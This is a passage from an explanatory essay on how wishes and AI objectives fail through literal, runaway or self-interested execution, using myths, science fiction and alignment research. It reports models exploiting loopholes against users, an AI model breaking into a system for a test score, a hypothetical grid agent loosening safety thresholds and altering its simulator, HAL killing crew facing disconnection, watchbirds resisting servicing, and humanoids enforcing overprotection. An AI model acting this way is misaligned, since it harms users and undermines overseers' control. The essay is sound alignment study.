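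Unlike the cleaning example, the golem type does show that an AI can cause harm through the means it uses, even when the task has a clear limit. A traveler who asks for a seat on a flight wants one seat, and adding "one is enough" wouldn't stop an AI from breaking into the booking system. If the flight has sold out, there may be no acceptable way to carry out the request as worded. Every outcome in W then has a low U, and a cooperative granter has to go outside W and report that it couldn't book the flight. In such a case, it helps to limit the AI's means, for example by giving it tools that can't reach the database or requiring a person to approve unusual steps.

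EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter reply to the essay, makes a similar complaint. Its author sees two problems, under-specification and excess capability, and asks why the agent hunting for Simon Willison's stray scroll bar could open browsers and build a screenshot tool. The author prefers to ask for the cause of the fault and the smallest reasonable fix. In the author's example, the model proposes either a three-line change to one page or a change to a component that eleven pages share, and a person approves the three lines. Asking for the smallest fix limits the work, and the approval step makes the model stop before it changes anything. The author also wants precise requests and a model that can fill in what they leave out, but doesn't think relying on the model's sense of what is reasonable can make a system safe.

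Bostrom's classification is older and broader, since his term "perverse instantiation" covers both literal and runaway execution. He uses it for an AI that satisfies its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". Wolf-Brenner quotes and criticizes this definition in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. Bostrom's example is a machine that has the goal of making people smile and paralyzes their faces. Danaher's explanation is that paralysis is more efficient than telling jokes, which makes this literal execution. If the machine instead chose paralysis because it produced the most smiling, this would be runaway execution.

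Bostrom has a separate term, "infrastructure profusion", for when a machine seizes vast resources in pursuit of a modest goal, as the paperclip maker does. Danaher regards this as a special form of perverse instantiation. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because a ban on touching people's faces wouldn't stop the paperclip maker from seizing resources.

Wolf-Brenner objects that "intentions" is too vague. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, its move 37 in the second game surprised everyone, including its creators. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The designers intended the program to win by the rules, but they could hardly have intended a move that none of them had thought of. Under a strict reading of the definition, this brilliant move counts as a perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner suspects that people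 are confusing what they didn't intend with what they didn't anticipate.

Judging outcomes by U rules out the AlphaGo case, because a surprising result that the wisher values isn't a failure. But a low U can come from an ordinary misunderstanding rather than a literal-genie failure. In another of Wolf-Brenner's examples, a vegetarian asks for a sandwich, and someone who doesn't know they're vegetarian gives them ham and cheese.

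### Granters with interests of their own

Some granters understand the wisher, bear no grudge, and still choose the reading that leaves the wisher worse off. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) set up this situation in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by telling language models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while also complying with a user, who then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. It hadn't misunderstood the request, because when asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly.

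A self-interested granter picks whatever in W is best for itself. Every ring it keeps is one the user doesn't get, so the effect is much the same as if it aimed at a low U. The answers to the diagnostic questions are mixed. Knowing the purpose didn't help, which suggests hostility, but clear wording did, since the stronger models generally complied when a request had only one reading. The experimenters supplied the conflict, so the results show that these models, which newer ones have since overtaken, could exploit a loophole when their instructions gave them a reason to, but not how often a model would look for one unprompted. Several of the models also usually gave more than one object.

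A single failed task can also combine mechanisms, as Schneier and Raghavan note of the two genies they describe. An agent might misread which concert you meant and then crowd out thousands of other buyers to get the wrong ticket, and better wording would prevent only the misreading.

### When indifference looks like malice

An indifferent granter that searches widely enough can do as much damage as a hostile one, so separating the two may seem pointless. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains why. A system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those. He treats the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas as the same story. Indifference can also look much like malice from outside. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency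 of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, describe a break-in that looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group but came from an AI model trying to get a high score on a test.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim. In their model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and more of one feature eventually means less of another. The machine's score covers only some of these features. If the machine settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If any omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a scored feature, and raise its score, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

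A machine that pursues only part of what people value can leave them better or worse off, depending on where they started. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two values, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Overall value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A machine that scores only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it began with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. A hostile machine free to act as it liked would reduce both to zero.

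According to Neth, indifference is sure to do harm eventually if some neglected feature is above its minimum now and losing it completely would leave people worse off than they are today, whatever they gained in return. This condition plausibly holds for most things people care about, but it is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

An indifferent AI and a hostile one would sometimes make the same choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that controls two railroad switches. Its values match those of the people in charge for three of the four possible settings. The fourth setting makes two trains crash. People assign it a value of 0, but the AI assigns it 1, the highest possible, so maximizing the AI's values means causing the crash.

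The same paper proves that in a world of continuous quantities, a flaw like this can pass any test that tolerates even slight disagreement. For example, someone could add a very thin spike to the human valuation at the worst state. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such valuations exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they call their construction unnatural. They favor designs that optimize less hard, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. With many actions to choose from, a random pick would probably miss a thin spike.

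So the damage alone may not reveal which kind of granter caused it. A better test is to change the wisher's preferences while keeping the words and the measure the same. A hostile granter will change its choice to thwart the new preferences, and an indifferent one won't. Choi and colleagues used a similar method to detect self-interest. They gave models a tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which can be grouped in two ways, and then repeated it with the tax rates swapped. A model that always read the rule the same way would get the lower rate only half the time. A model exploiting loopholes would change its reading to get the lower rate, and Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most inclined to do so.

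The distinction also affects when to intervene. Neth suggests letting a system pursue an imperfect objective while things are improving and stopping it once they start to get worse. People would only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, not measure everything that matters. This is reasonable with an indifferent granter, which may do a lot of good before it does harm. It is less safe with a hostile granter, because early improvement could be part of the trap. Neth adds that the plan depends on people being able to switch the system off, and that an AI may not let them.

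## Can a wish be worded so carefully that it is safe?

If nobody can stop a granter once it has started, the wording has to be right the first time. Two demon kings in Hindu tradition tried to get it right by listing the things that might kill them.

In the Bhagavata Purana, a Sanskrit scripture, the demon king Hiranyakashipu wants to live forever and performs austerities so severe that the creator god Brahma offers him a boon. He asks that nothing Brahma has created should kill him, that he should not die indoors or outdoors, by day or by night, on the ground or in the sky, and that no weapon, human, animal, god or demon should kill him. Brahma grants all of it. Hiranyakashipu conquers the world and torments his son for worshiping the god Vishnu. Then Vishnu bursts out of a pillar as Narasimha, half man and half lion. In the usual telling it is dusk. Narasimha sits in a doorway, lays the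 king across his lap, and tears him open with his claws.

Hiranyakashipu covered the obvious cases. He named both day and night, and both indoors and outdoors, assuming that every moment and place must be one or the other. The gaps were at the boundaries between these categories. He could have added dusk and doorways, but then somebody could have asked exactly when dusk begins. Brahma kept his promise and had no part in the trick. A different god, who wanted the king dead, found a way around the promise. So someone hostile may exploit the wording of a wish even when the granter means no harm.

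Ravana, the villain of the Ramayana, first asks Brahma for immortality, and Brahma refuses. Ravana then asks that gods, demons, serpents and several other kinds of powerful being be unable to kill him. He deliberately leaves out humans because he thinks of them as straw. Vishnu is born as a human prince, Rama, and kills him. Ravana worded his wish clearly, but he was wrong about who could hurt him, so he left humans off the list. Even immortality might have disappointed him, since Tithonus, in Greek myth, received it and went on aging.

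In the Open-Source Wish Project, people worked together online to write wishes with no loopholes. Its organizers assumed that a genie would look for the cruelest reading of any wish. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes version 1.1 of its wish for immortality in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The wisher asks for a healthy and apparently normal version of their current body, which will heal three standard deviations faster than average given the medical technology available. The wisher also asks for protection from any injury or illness that causes disability or pain for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in any year.

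Whoever worded this wish clearly thought hard about the numbers. With only the ten-day limit, a genie could inflict ten days of illness, allow one healthy day and start again. The yearly limit prevents that, but fifteen days of agony every year, forever, would still satisfy both limits. The healing clause depends on how fast other people heal, so if a genie made everyone heal at the same speed, three standard deviations above the average would be no improvement.

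In the 2014 rules of the fantasy role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, the Wish spell offers a menu of effects with fixed limits, such as copying any spell of the eighth level or lower, or creating one nonmagical object worth up to 25,000 gold pieces. Players can also ask for anything else, but they must state such a wish "as precisely as possible", and the Dungeon Master, who runs the game, decides the result. A greater wish is more likely to go wrong. For example, wishing a villain dead might send the player's character forward to a time when the villain is no longer alive, which takes the character out of the game.

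The listed effects are the safe part of the spell, because the game's designers decided in advance what each one does and how large it can be. For any other wish, careful wording helps only as much as the Dungeon Master allows.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, built his essay around the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no malice. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If you specify heads and flip a coin, you will see heads. You can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. With a 99% chance after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favor of tails. To get as much of something as possible, you make a reset less likely as the amount goes up. The pump can't violate the laws of physics, and it breaks down if you ask for something too unlikely.

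In the story, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has scanners that can match shapes. You hold up a photograph of your mother, select her whole body, and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. Then the gas main explodes and flings her broken body into the air, away from the center.

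The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. A reset is almost certain in any future where the user presses it, so the pump is very unlikely to produce a future with a press in it. This is meant to rule out outcomes that would upset the user enough to press the button, but it also favors outcomes where the user is dead or unconscious and can't press it. For example, a burning beam might fall on the user as they reach for the button.

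Suppose you guard against explosions by making a reset almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. Now your mother falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts the wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project. He defines your mother as the woman who gave birth to you and shares half your genes, and wishes for her to be outside the boundaries of the nearest burning building. He rules out exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. He stops there because he could keep adding clauses indefinitely.

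He explains why there is always another clause to add. When you consider blowing up a building with your mother in it, you imagine the explosion, foresee that she would die, and reject the plan because you want her alive. Your brain has no stored rule against that plan. A clause added to the wish records one such judgment but not the values that led to it. To cover everything with clauses, the wish would have to become a table listing your verdict on every possible course of events.

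You might do better by asking for what you wanted, which was for her to live. But you would also want her not to be badly burned. You wouldn't want a giant purple monster to carry her out either, though you'd prefer that to leaving her in the fire. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her. You would not want to trade another person's life for hers, but you might hesitate to refuse if that person were a convicted murderer. You might also hesitate if saving her meant destroying every surviving copy of a piece by Bach. Some of these answers might change if she had only eighteen months to live.

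The original wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans that they would find abhorrent. Yudkowsky gives a parallel from biology. Some early biologists thought that if natural selection favored small groups, animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding, which is the solution the biologists themselves would have chosen. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, they got cannibalism instead, especially of immature females.

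Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely ask to do whatever you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, including the pump, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that a complete description of that morality would be finite but not small.

A safe wish doesn't have to contain a whole morality if the granter already shares the wisher's values. With a genie like that, he considers even a wish as short as "do what I should wish for" safe. A granter like the pump doesn't share those values, so the wisher has to put all of them into the wish.

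In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, objecting that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had once thought superintelligent machines would have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about how complex those values are. That complexity affects the goals you would have to give a machine, rather than what it could know. Whether modern language models refute the essay is a separate dispute, and the pump example doesn't settle it because the pump doesn't understand anything.

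A comment below Yudkowsky's essay suggests that requiring an entire morality is slightly too strict. Suppose you wish for long life, and the genie has to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. If it chose wrongly, you would hardly mind. Turning you into a fungal colony would be far worse, but that mistake is also much easier to avoid. The hard choices tend to matter least, so a genie with roughly the right values could still be worth asking. This argument offers some reassurance about a granter that tries to work out what you want, but not about the pump.

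### Modest wishes and modest granters

The essay's conclusion may also be too strong for small requests. People rarely get out of a burning building because it exploded, so a device that only made sure your mother got out should do it in some ordinary way.

We can use invented numbers to see how far this objection goes. Suppose that, without the pump, there is a 3% chance that firefighters bring her out to a spot 20 meters from the center of the building, a 1% chance that she jumps and lands at the same distance, and a 0.01% chance that an explosion throws her 200 meters. In every other future she stays inside, and the pump resets.

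The pump then produces each exit with a probability proportional to its natural chance times the weight the wish gives it. If all exits have equal weight, the explosion gets 0.0001 out of 0.0401, or about 0.25%. If the weight is the cube of the distance, the firefighters get 0.03 × 20³ = 240, the jump gets 80, and the explosion gets 0.0001 × 200³ = 800, or about 71% of the total.

| What the wish rewards | Firefighters | Jump | Explosion |
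|---|---|---|---|
| Any exit, equally | 74.8% | 24.9% | 0.25% |
| Distance | 73.2% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Distance squared | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Distance cubed | 21.4% | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| Any exit of at least 100 meters, equally | 0% | 0% | 100% |

So the objection is right about the simplest wish. A wish for any exit makes each way out as likely as it is in the futures where she would have got out anyway. That includes a one in four chance of a jump, an ordinary danger that a patch can deal with. If the wish rules out windows, the chance that firefighters get her out rises to 99.7%.

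The same patch on the cubed wish raises the firefighters' share only to 23%. Ruling out explosions as well leaves only the firefighters among the listed outcomes, but there might also be a one-in-a-million accident, which nobody thought to list, that would carry her two kilometers. Under the cubed wish, that accident would have a weight of 8,000 and reduce the firefighters' share to 3%. Under the wish for any exit, it would make almost no difference. A wish for as much distance as possible makes rare cases important, and people fail to list those cases.

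The wish in the last row of the table sounds modest because it requires no more than getting her 100 meters away, but only an explosion would do that. A wish is modest in the relevant sense if ordinary events would often satisfy it.

A weaker device might examine a fixed number of possible futures, chosen at random, and pick the one that takes her farthest. With 100 futures, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets her out, and only a 1% chance that one of them contains the explosion. With 10,000 futures, the chance of an explosion is 63%, and with 100,000 it is close to certain. The same wish can therefore be fairly safe with a weak device but deadly with a strong one.

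Yudkowsky allows for this, since he puts weak genies in a category of their own. But people mostly want a powerful granter for things that ordinary events won't bring about. Firefighters do rescue people, so the pump can select an ordinary rescue. No ordinary event cures an incurable disease, so even a plainly worded wish for a cure would push the pump toward something strange.

The arithmetic also suggests that the regret button deserves more credit than it gets in the story. Suppose you would press it after a jump or an explosion unless you were too badly hurt to do so. If an explosion disables you half the time, its weight under the cubed wish falls from 800 to 400 and the jump's weight falls to zero, so the explosion's share of the total is still 62.5%. If an explosion disables you only one time in a hundred, its share is about 3%. The button helps against harms that leave you able to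 press it, but the pump will make harms that disable you relatively more likely.

### What happens to whatever the wish leaves out

Your wish to the pump mentioned your mother's distance from the building and nothing else you cared about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a machine pushes omitted features to their lowest level if it settles into a final state. They also worked out when such an omission will always leave people badly off.

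A further result uses the same model, with its limited resources and partial score, and adds two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. If both hold and the machine keeps pursuing the same objective for as long as it can improve its score, people eventually end up below any given level of value, whichever features the objective covers and whatever method the machine uses. Without the first condition, some incomplete objectives do not lead to this outcome.

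The first condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of a feature adds less value relative to its cost than the one before, under some technical assumptions about how values and costs add up. A trade that is worthwhile at first eventually stops being so.

For example, suppose a household has 30 units to divide among food (x), rent (y) and medicine (z), and the true value of a budget is ln x + ln y + ln z. The natural logarithm, ln, gives each extra unit less value than the one before. The wish covers only food and rent, so its score is ln x + ln y.

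| Food, rent, medicine | Score on the wish | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 14 | 4.16 | 6.80 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 12, 12, 6 | 4.97 | 6.76 |
| 14.95, 14.95, 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |

The score rises throughout the table. True value also rises at first, because the household was spending too much on medicine, so anyone judging the wish by its early results would have thought it a good one. True value then collapses. Spending the last 0.1 units on food and rent would add only about 0.007 to the score, while true value would fall without limit.

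Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of an online content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they can put only two of these into the score. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually drops below where it started.

Mentioning medicine would fix the household's wish, but real wishes also omit things that nobody has thought of. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose don't need a complete list. In one, the machine could leave everything the wish doesn't mention unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, this is safe but useless, because with medicine fixed at 14, the household has 16 units left, which it already splits evenly between food and rent. It is also hard to make a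 machine leave many things alone when you can't say what they are.

People could also change the wish as they go, which works best together with the first remedy. In each round, the wish covers what the household most needs more of and what it could most easily spare, and the machine holds everything else fixed. Starting from (8, 8, 14), a round on food and medicine leads to (11, 8, 11), which is worth 6.88. A round on rent and medicine then leads to (11, 9.5, 9.5), worth 6.90, and further rounds approach the best split. No single wish in the series is complete or even good for long. The method requires people to know what they are short of. It also requires a granter that doesn't change the world faster than they can react or stop them from revising the wish.

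### How long would a safe wish have to be?

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the length of a safe wish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derived a minimum for an idealized case. A designer sends a message about what they value. From it comes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and an agent that knows how its environment works pursues that objective as well as possible. For the average result to reach a safety threshold V, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's values:

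bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures how reachable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, roughly in line with the number of bits needed to pick one out. In full, D = V log(V/ε) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − ε)), where ε is a small number that reflects how little value an agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary objective.

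The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the message has to describe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains a company's software. Describing a single outcome, meaning everything the agent will observe from now on, might take terabytes, and the message might need millions or billions of such descriptions, more than anyone could supply.

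However, the formula alone doesn't give such a large number. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The bound becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this or far harder to reach. That may be true of a powerful agent in a complicated world, but the proof takes it as given.

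The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But somebody who doesn't want their mother to die in an explosion probably doesn't want her to die in a flood either. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes, where outcomes in the same group have equal value and the values of different groups are unrelated, and argue that 1/p may stay just as large. This holds if the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If there are many independent ways into a group, the agent is more likely to reach it, and the minimum falls. So the result best supports Yudkowsky's conclusion for a granter that can't generalize from what it has heard.

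Patches do little to solve the problem in this model. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid and is scored on preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them, but it couldn't list every possible failure beforehand.

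An agent that acts at random, by contrast, would probably do little damage to the grid, because causing a serious blackout takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also proved that if the agent's power is limited by the right amount, even a very short message can convey an objective that does better than acting with no information, as long as some of the uninformed choices are better than others. This fits the weaker version of the pump, which usually got your mother out when it examined 100 futures but almost certainly killed her when it examined 100,000.

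### Why short contracts work

Contracts leave out almost everything too, and people rely on them every day. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't intend to deliver any if a hurricane destroys the crop, but the agreement includes neither condition.

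Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people can't normally write a contract that covers every situation. Drafters can't foresee everything, and trying to foresee more costs money. Some conditions are too hard to describe clearly, or too hard for a court to check. People may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a court decide when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the same reasons apply when designers specify what they want from an AI system, and they regard the resulting errors as routine and largely unavoidable.

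"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a hired worker. Each gets a reward for every box carried across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, because its reward doesn't mention vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention them either, but she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, she might get a bad reputation, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract contains implied terms, which courts and custom supply. These terms also protect her, since she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

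Adding "don't break anything" to the robot's instructions would not reproduce these terms. The worker should probably let the vase break if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but perhaps not if those people consider the vase sacred. She has to judge what the community would condemn in each case, and she or her employer can ask a lawyer when that isn't clear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can learn to predict how a community would judge an action and that count its disapproval against the action.

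Contract theory also gives a reason to be wary of precise clauses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on paying people who have several duties. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time on things that are hard to test, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. A carefully worded wish can go wrong in the same way if it spells out only what is easy to measure.

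The comparison with contracts is limited because courts mostly act after the harm, and they often award money, which wouldn't bring your mother back. Courts also need some power over the person who did the harm. The Outcome Pump has no wages to lose, no reputation and no sense of shame, so nothing outside your wish can make up for what you left out.

### Where careful wording helps

Careful wording helps most when the granter is cooperative but missing a fact. The vegetarian would have got a different sandwich by adding one word to the request. A cooperative granter can supply most exclusions itself, so the wisher's effort is better spent explaining whatever is unusual about the request.

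A few exclusions can also be enough for a literal granter that has few ways to act, such as the menu in the Wish spell or a vending machine. Exclusions get harder to write as the granter gains more tools, because each new tool may bring shortcuts that the wisher has never seen.

With a runaway granter, a limit can replace many exclusions. In the pump example, changing "as far as possible" to "out of the building" cut the explosion's share from 71% to 0.25%, even though the new wording doesn't mention explosions. This works only if there is an ordinary way to get the result.

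A longer wish mainly makes the remaining gaps harder for a hostile granter or third party to find. That can still help a lot if the enemy has limited skill or patience. Hiranyakashipu's boon protected him from every god except Vishnu, who took a form that the king hadn't thought to list.

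## How did writers move the story from genies to machines?

Like the demon kings, Isaac Asimov used a list for protection, but his protected people from robots and ranked its items. According to Roger Clarke, who writes on information technology, Asimov drew it up in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. Clarke quotes Asimov as calling his robots "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Treating robots as engineered machines changed the plot, because nobody can look inside a genie, but somebody can go through a machine's rules and work out why it went wrong.

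Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer recite the Three Laws of Robotics, which amount to this:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

As written, the laws form a strict ranking. A robot choosing between two actions compares them by the First Law, turns to the Second only if they tie, and turns to the Third only if they tie again. Even a trivial order would therefore outweigh any danger to the robot.

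### One order too weak, another too strong

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, will die from the heat unless they get selenium to repair their station. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy where to find some and adds, "Go get it." Five hours later, Speedy is circling the selenium pool and singing Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out that the laws in a robot's brain are forces of different strengths. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger increases as Speedy gets closer.

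Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes the robot away with a strength of 6 at the pool and 2 less for each mile from it. The forces balance two miles out, so Speedy circles there. The engineers throw down chemicals that release more of the gas, hoping to drive Speedy back to them. If this raises the push by 2 everywhere, the balance point only moves out to three miles, and it moves back in when the gas drifts away. An order with a strength of 8 would have sent Speedy all the way to the pool. Even the casual order would have done this under a strict ranking.

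Powell ends the deadlock by walking out into the sunlight until he can't get back alone, and the First Law makes Speedy run to help him. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the robot returns in 42 minutes.

The literal-genie failure is in the makers' instructions rather than Donovan's order, which Speedy never carries out. Speedy follows the makers' instructions exactly, and as a result it neither fetches the selenium nor comes home. Explaining the purpose of the order would probably have helped. Donovan said that they needed selenium, but not that they would die without it. If Speedy had known this, the First Law would have pushed it toward the pool.

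"Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story that Asimov (1950) collected in *I, Robot*, starts with robots being too protective under the First Law. Physicists at a space station sometimes expose themselves to gamma rays for short, safe periods. Robots keep rushing in to drag them out, and the stronger rays destroy the robots' brains. Ordering them to stay away fails because the First Law outranks obedience. The robots argue that a man who can safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. So the government orders a dozen robots built with only half of the First Law. They must not harm people, but they can let people come to harm.

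A physicist insults one of these robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to "go lose yourself". It hides among 62 robots that look identical but have the full First Law. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, orders all 63 to tell the truth, and they all deny being Nestor 10. The Three Laws rank orders below human safety, but they don't rank one order against another. Nestor 10 keeps following the physicist's order because he had the most authority over it and spoke with the greatest possible urgency. His tone made the order too strong, the opposite of the problem in "Runaround", where the speaker's tone made an order too weak.

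Calvin tries to expose Nestor 10 by dropping a weight toward a man and telling the robots that deadly electric cables lie in the way. The normal robots should run to save him even if it kills them. None of them moves, because one robot, presumably Nestor 10, has persuaded the others that a robot that dies on the way saves nobody and can't help anyone later. The First Law still forbids harm through inaction, but whether sitting still counts as harmful depends on what a robot believes it could achieve by moving, and another robot can change that belief by arguing.

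Cutting half a sentence from the law got rid of a nuisance but created a new loophole that made murder possible. Calvin points out that a robot could drop a heavy weight over somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

### Machines that protect people too much

In "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), Jack Williamson imagined a world where nobody can shorten the law its machines follow. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, discovers a new shop run by sleek machines called humanoids. They offer free trials, and their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". That evening, Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door, because he once hoped to be an engineer.

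The humanoids forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* adds that they operate on the brains of people who resist, and remove even the memory of rebelling. In practice, they put guarding people ahead of "serve and obey", which comes first in their motto. This is runaway execution, because a life can always be made a little safer.

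The surgery also defeats the obvious remedy of letting people object, because it removes their desire to object. Anyone who asked the owners about their humanoids would hear only praise. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump bypassed objections differently, by favoring futures in which the user couldn't press the regret button.

*Perfect Servants* argues that Asimov's laws and Williamson's motto are basically the same rules. The gamma-ray episode supports this, since Asimov's robots also protected people from risks they had sensibly chosen to take. The physicists were better off than Williamson's characters mainly because somebody could still request different robots.

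In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), flying machines stun people who are about to commit murder. Their designers define murder as violence by one living organism that stops the functions of another. Without the ability to learn, the watchbirds would catch only about 70% of murders, so each one works out new signs of murder and shares them with the rest. The first week goes very well. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and others stop an execution. An old man's heart gives out when a watchbird stops him from killing a fly, and a patient dies while another keeps his surgeon from operating. Eventually the watchbirds count cars, radios and the Earth as living, so farmers can't plow.

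Killing cattle fits the definition as written, so better wording would have saved the slaughterhouse worker some pain. The engineer Macintyre acknowledges this when he says, "We ought to have qualified the conditions." But no ordinary reader would have applied the definition to a car. The machines changed what they took "living" to mean without any change in the wording, so checking the wording beforehand would not have revealed this second fault.

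Gelsen, a manufacturer, replies that they can't qualify the conditions properly without knowing what murder is and why, and that if they knew, they wouldn't need watchbirds. He is right that the missing conditions are hard to write, but he goes too far, since people who know exactly what murder is still can't be everywhere at once.

When technicians start switching the watchbirds off, the rest conclude that they are living organisms too and stop coming in for their weekly service. Sheckley's machines thus derive a law of self-preservation from the ban on killing, whereas Asimov had to give his robots one. They ignore famine because starving somebody isn't an act, which is the same gap that Calvin found in the shortened First Law. As their definition of murder widens, they count more murders, decide that mild shocks aren't working, and start to kill. The manufacturers send up armored Hawks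 to destroy them, leaving out the restricting circuits to save time. At the end, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to hunt.

### Nothing, and HAL

Stanisław Lem treated the problem comically in "How the World Was Saved", from *The Cyberiad* (1965). An inventor builds a machine that can make anything beginning with N, and his rival orders it to make Nothing. At first the machine sits idle, which is a harmless reading of the order. The rival rejects that reading because he wants to win an argument. He insists that true Nothing is more than idleness, and the machine begins to delete the universe. It stops when he begs it to, but it can restore only things that begin with N.

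HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has to work honestly with two astronauts while hiding the purpose of their mission from them. The people who gave it both duties saw nothing odd in this, since people often keep secrets from colleagues. The conflict leads HAL into errors, the astronauts plan to disconnect it, and it starts killing the crew. Asimov's laws would have resolved the conflict, because they rank human life above any order to keep a secret. This is a good argument for ranking a machine's duties, but ranking may not be enough, since Speedy's makers thought they had ranked its duties too.

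### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that more can come out of a machine than people put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that people might not understand such a machine's decisions until long after it had acted on them.

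Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have turned the machine off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient can't sense their position and falls over. He also imagines the sorcerer's apprentice drowning while searching his master's library for the spell that stops the broom. He concludes that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, its purpose had better be the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

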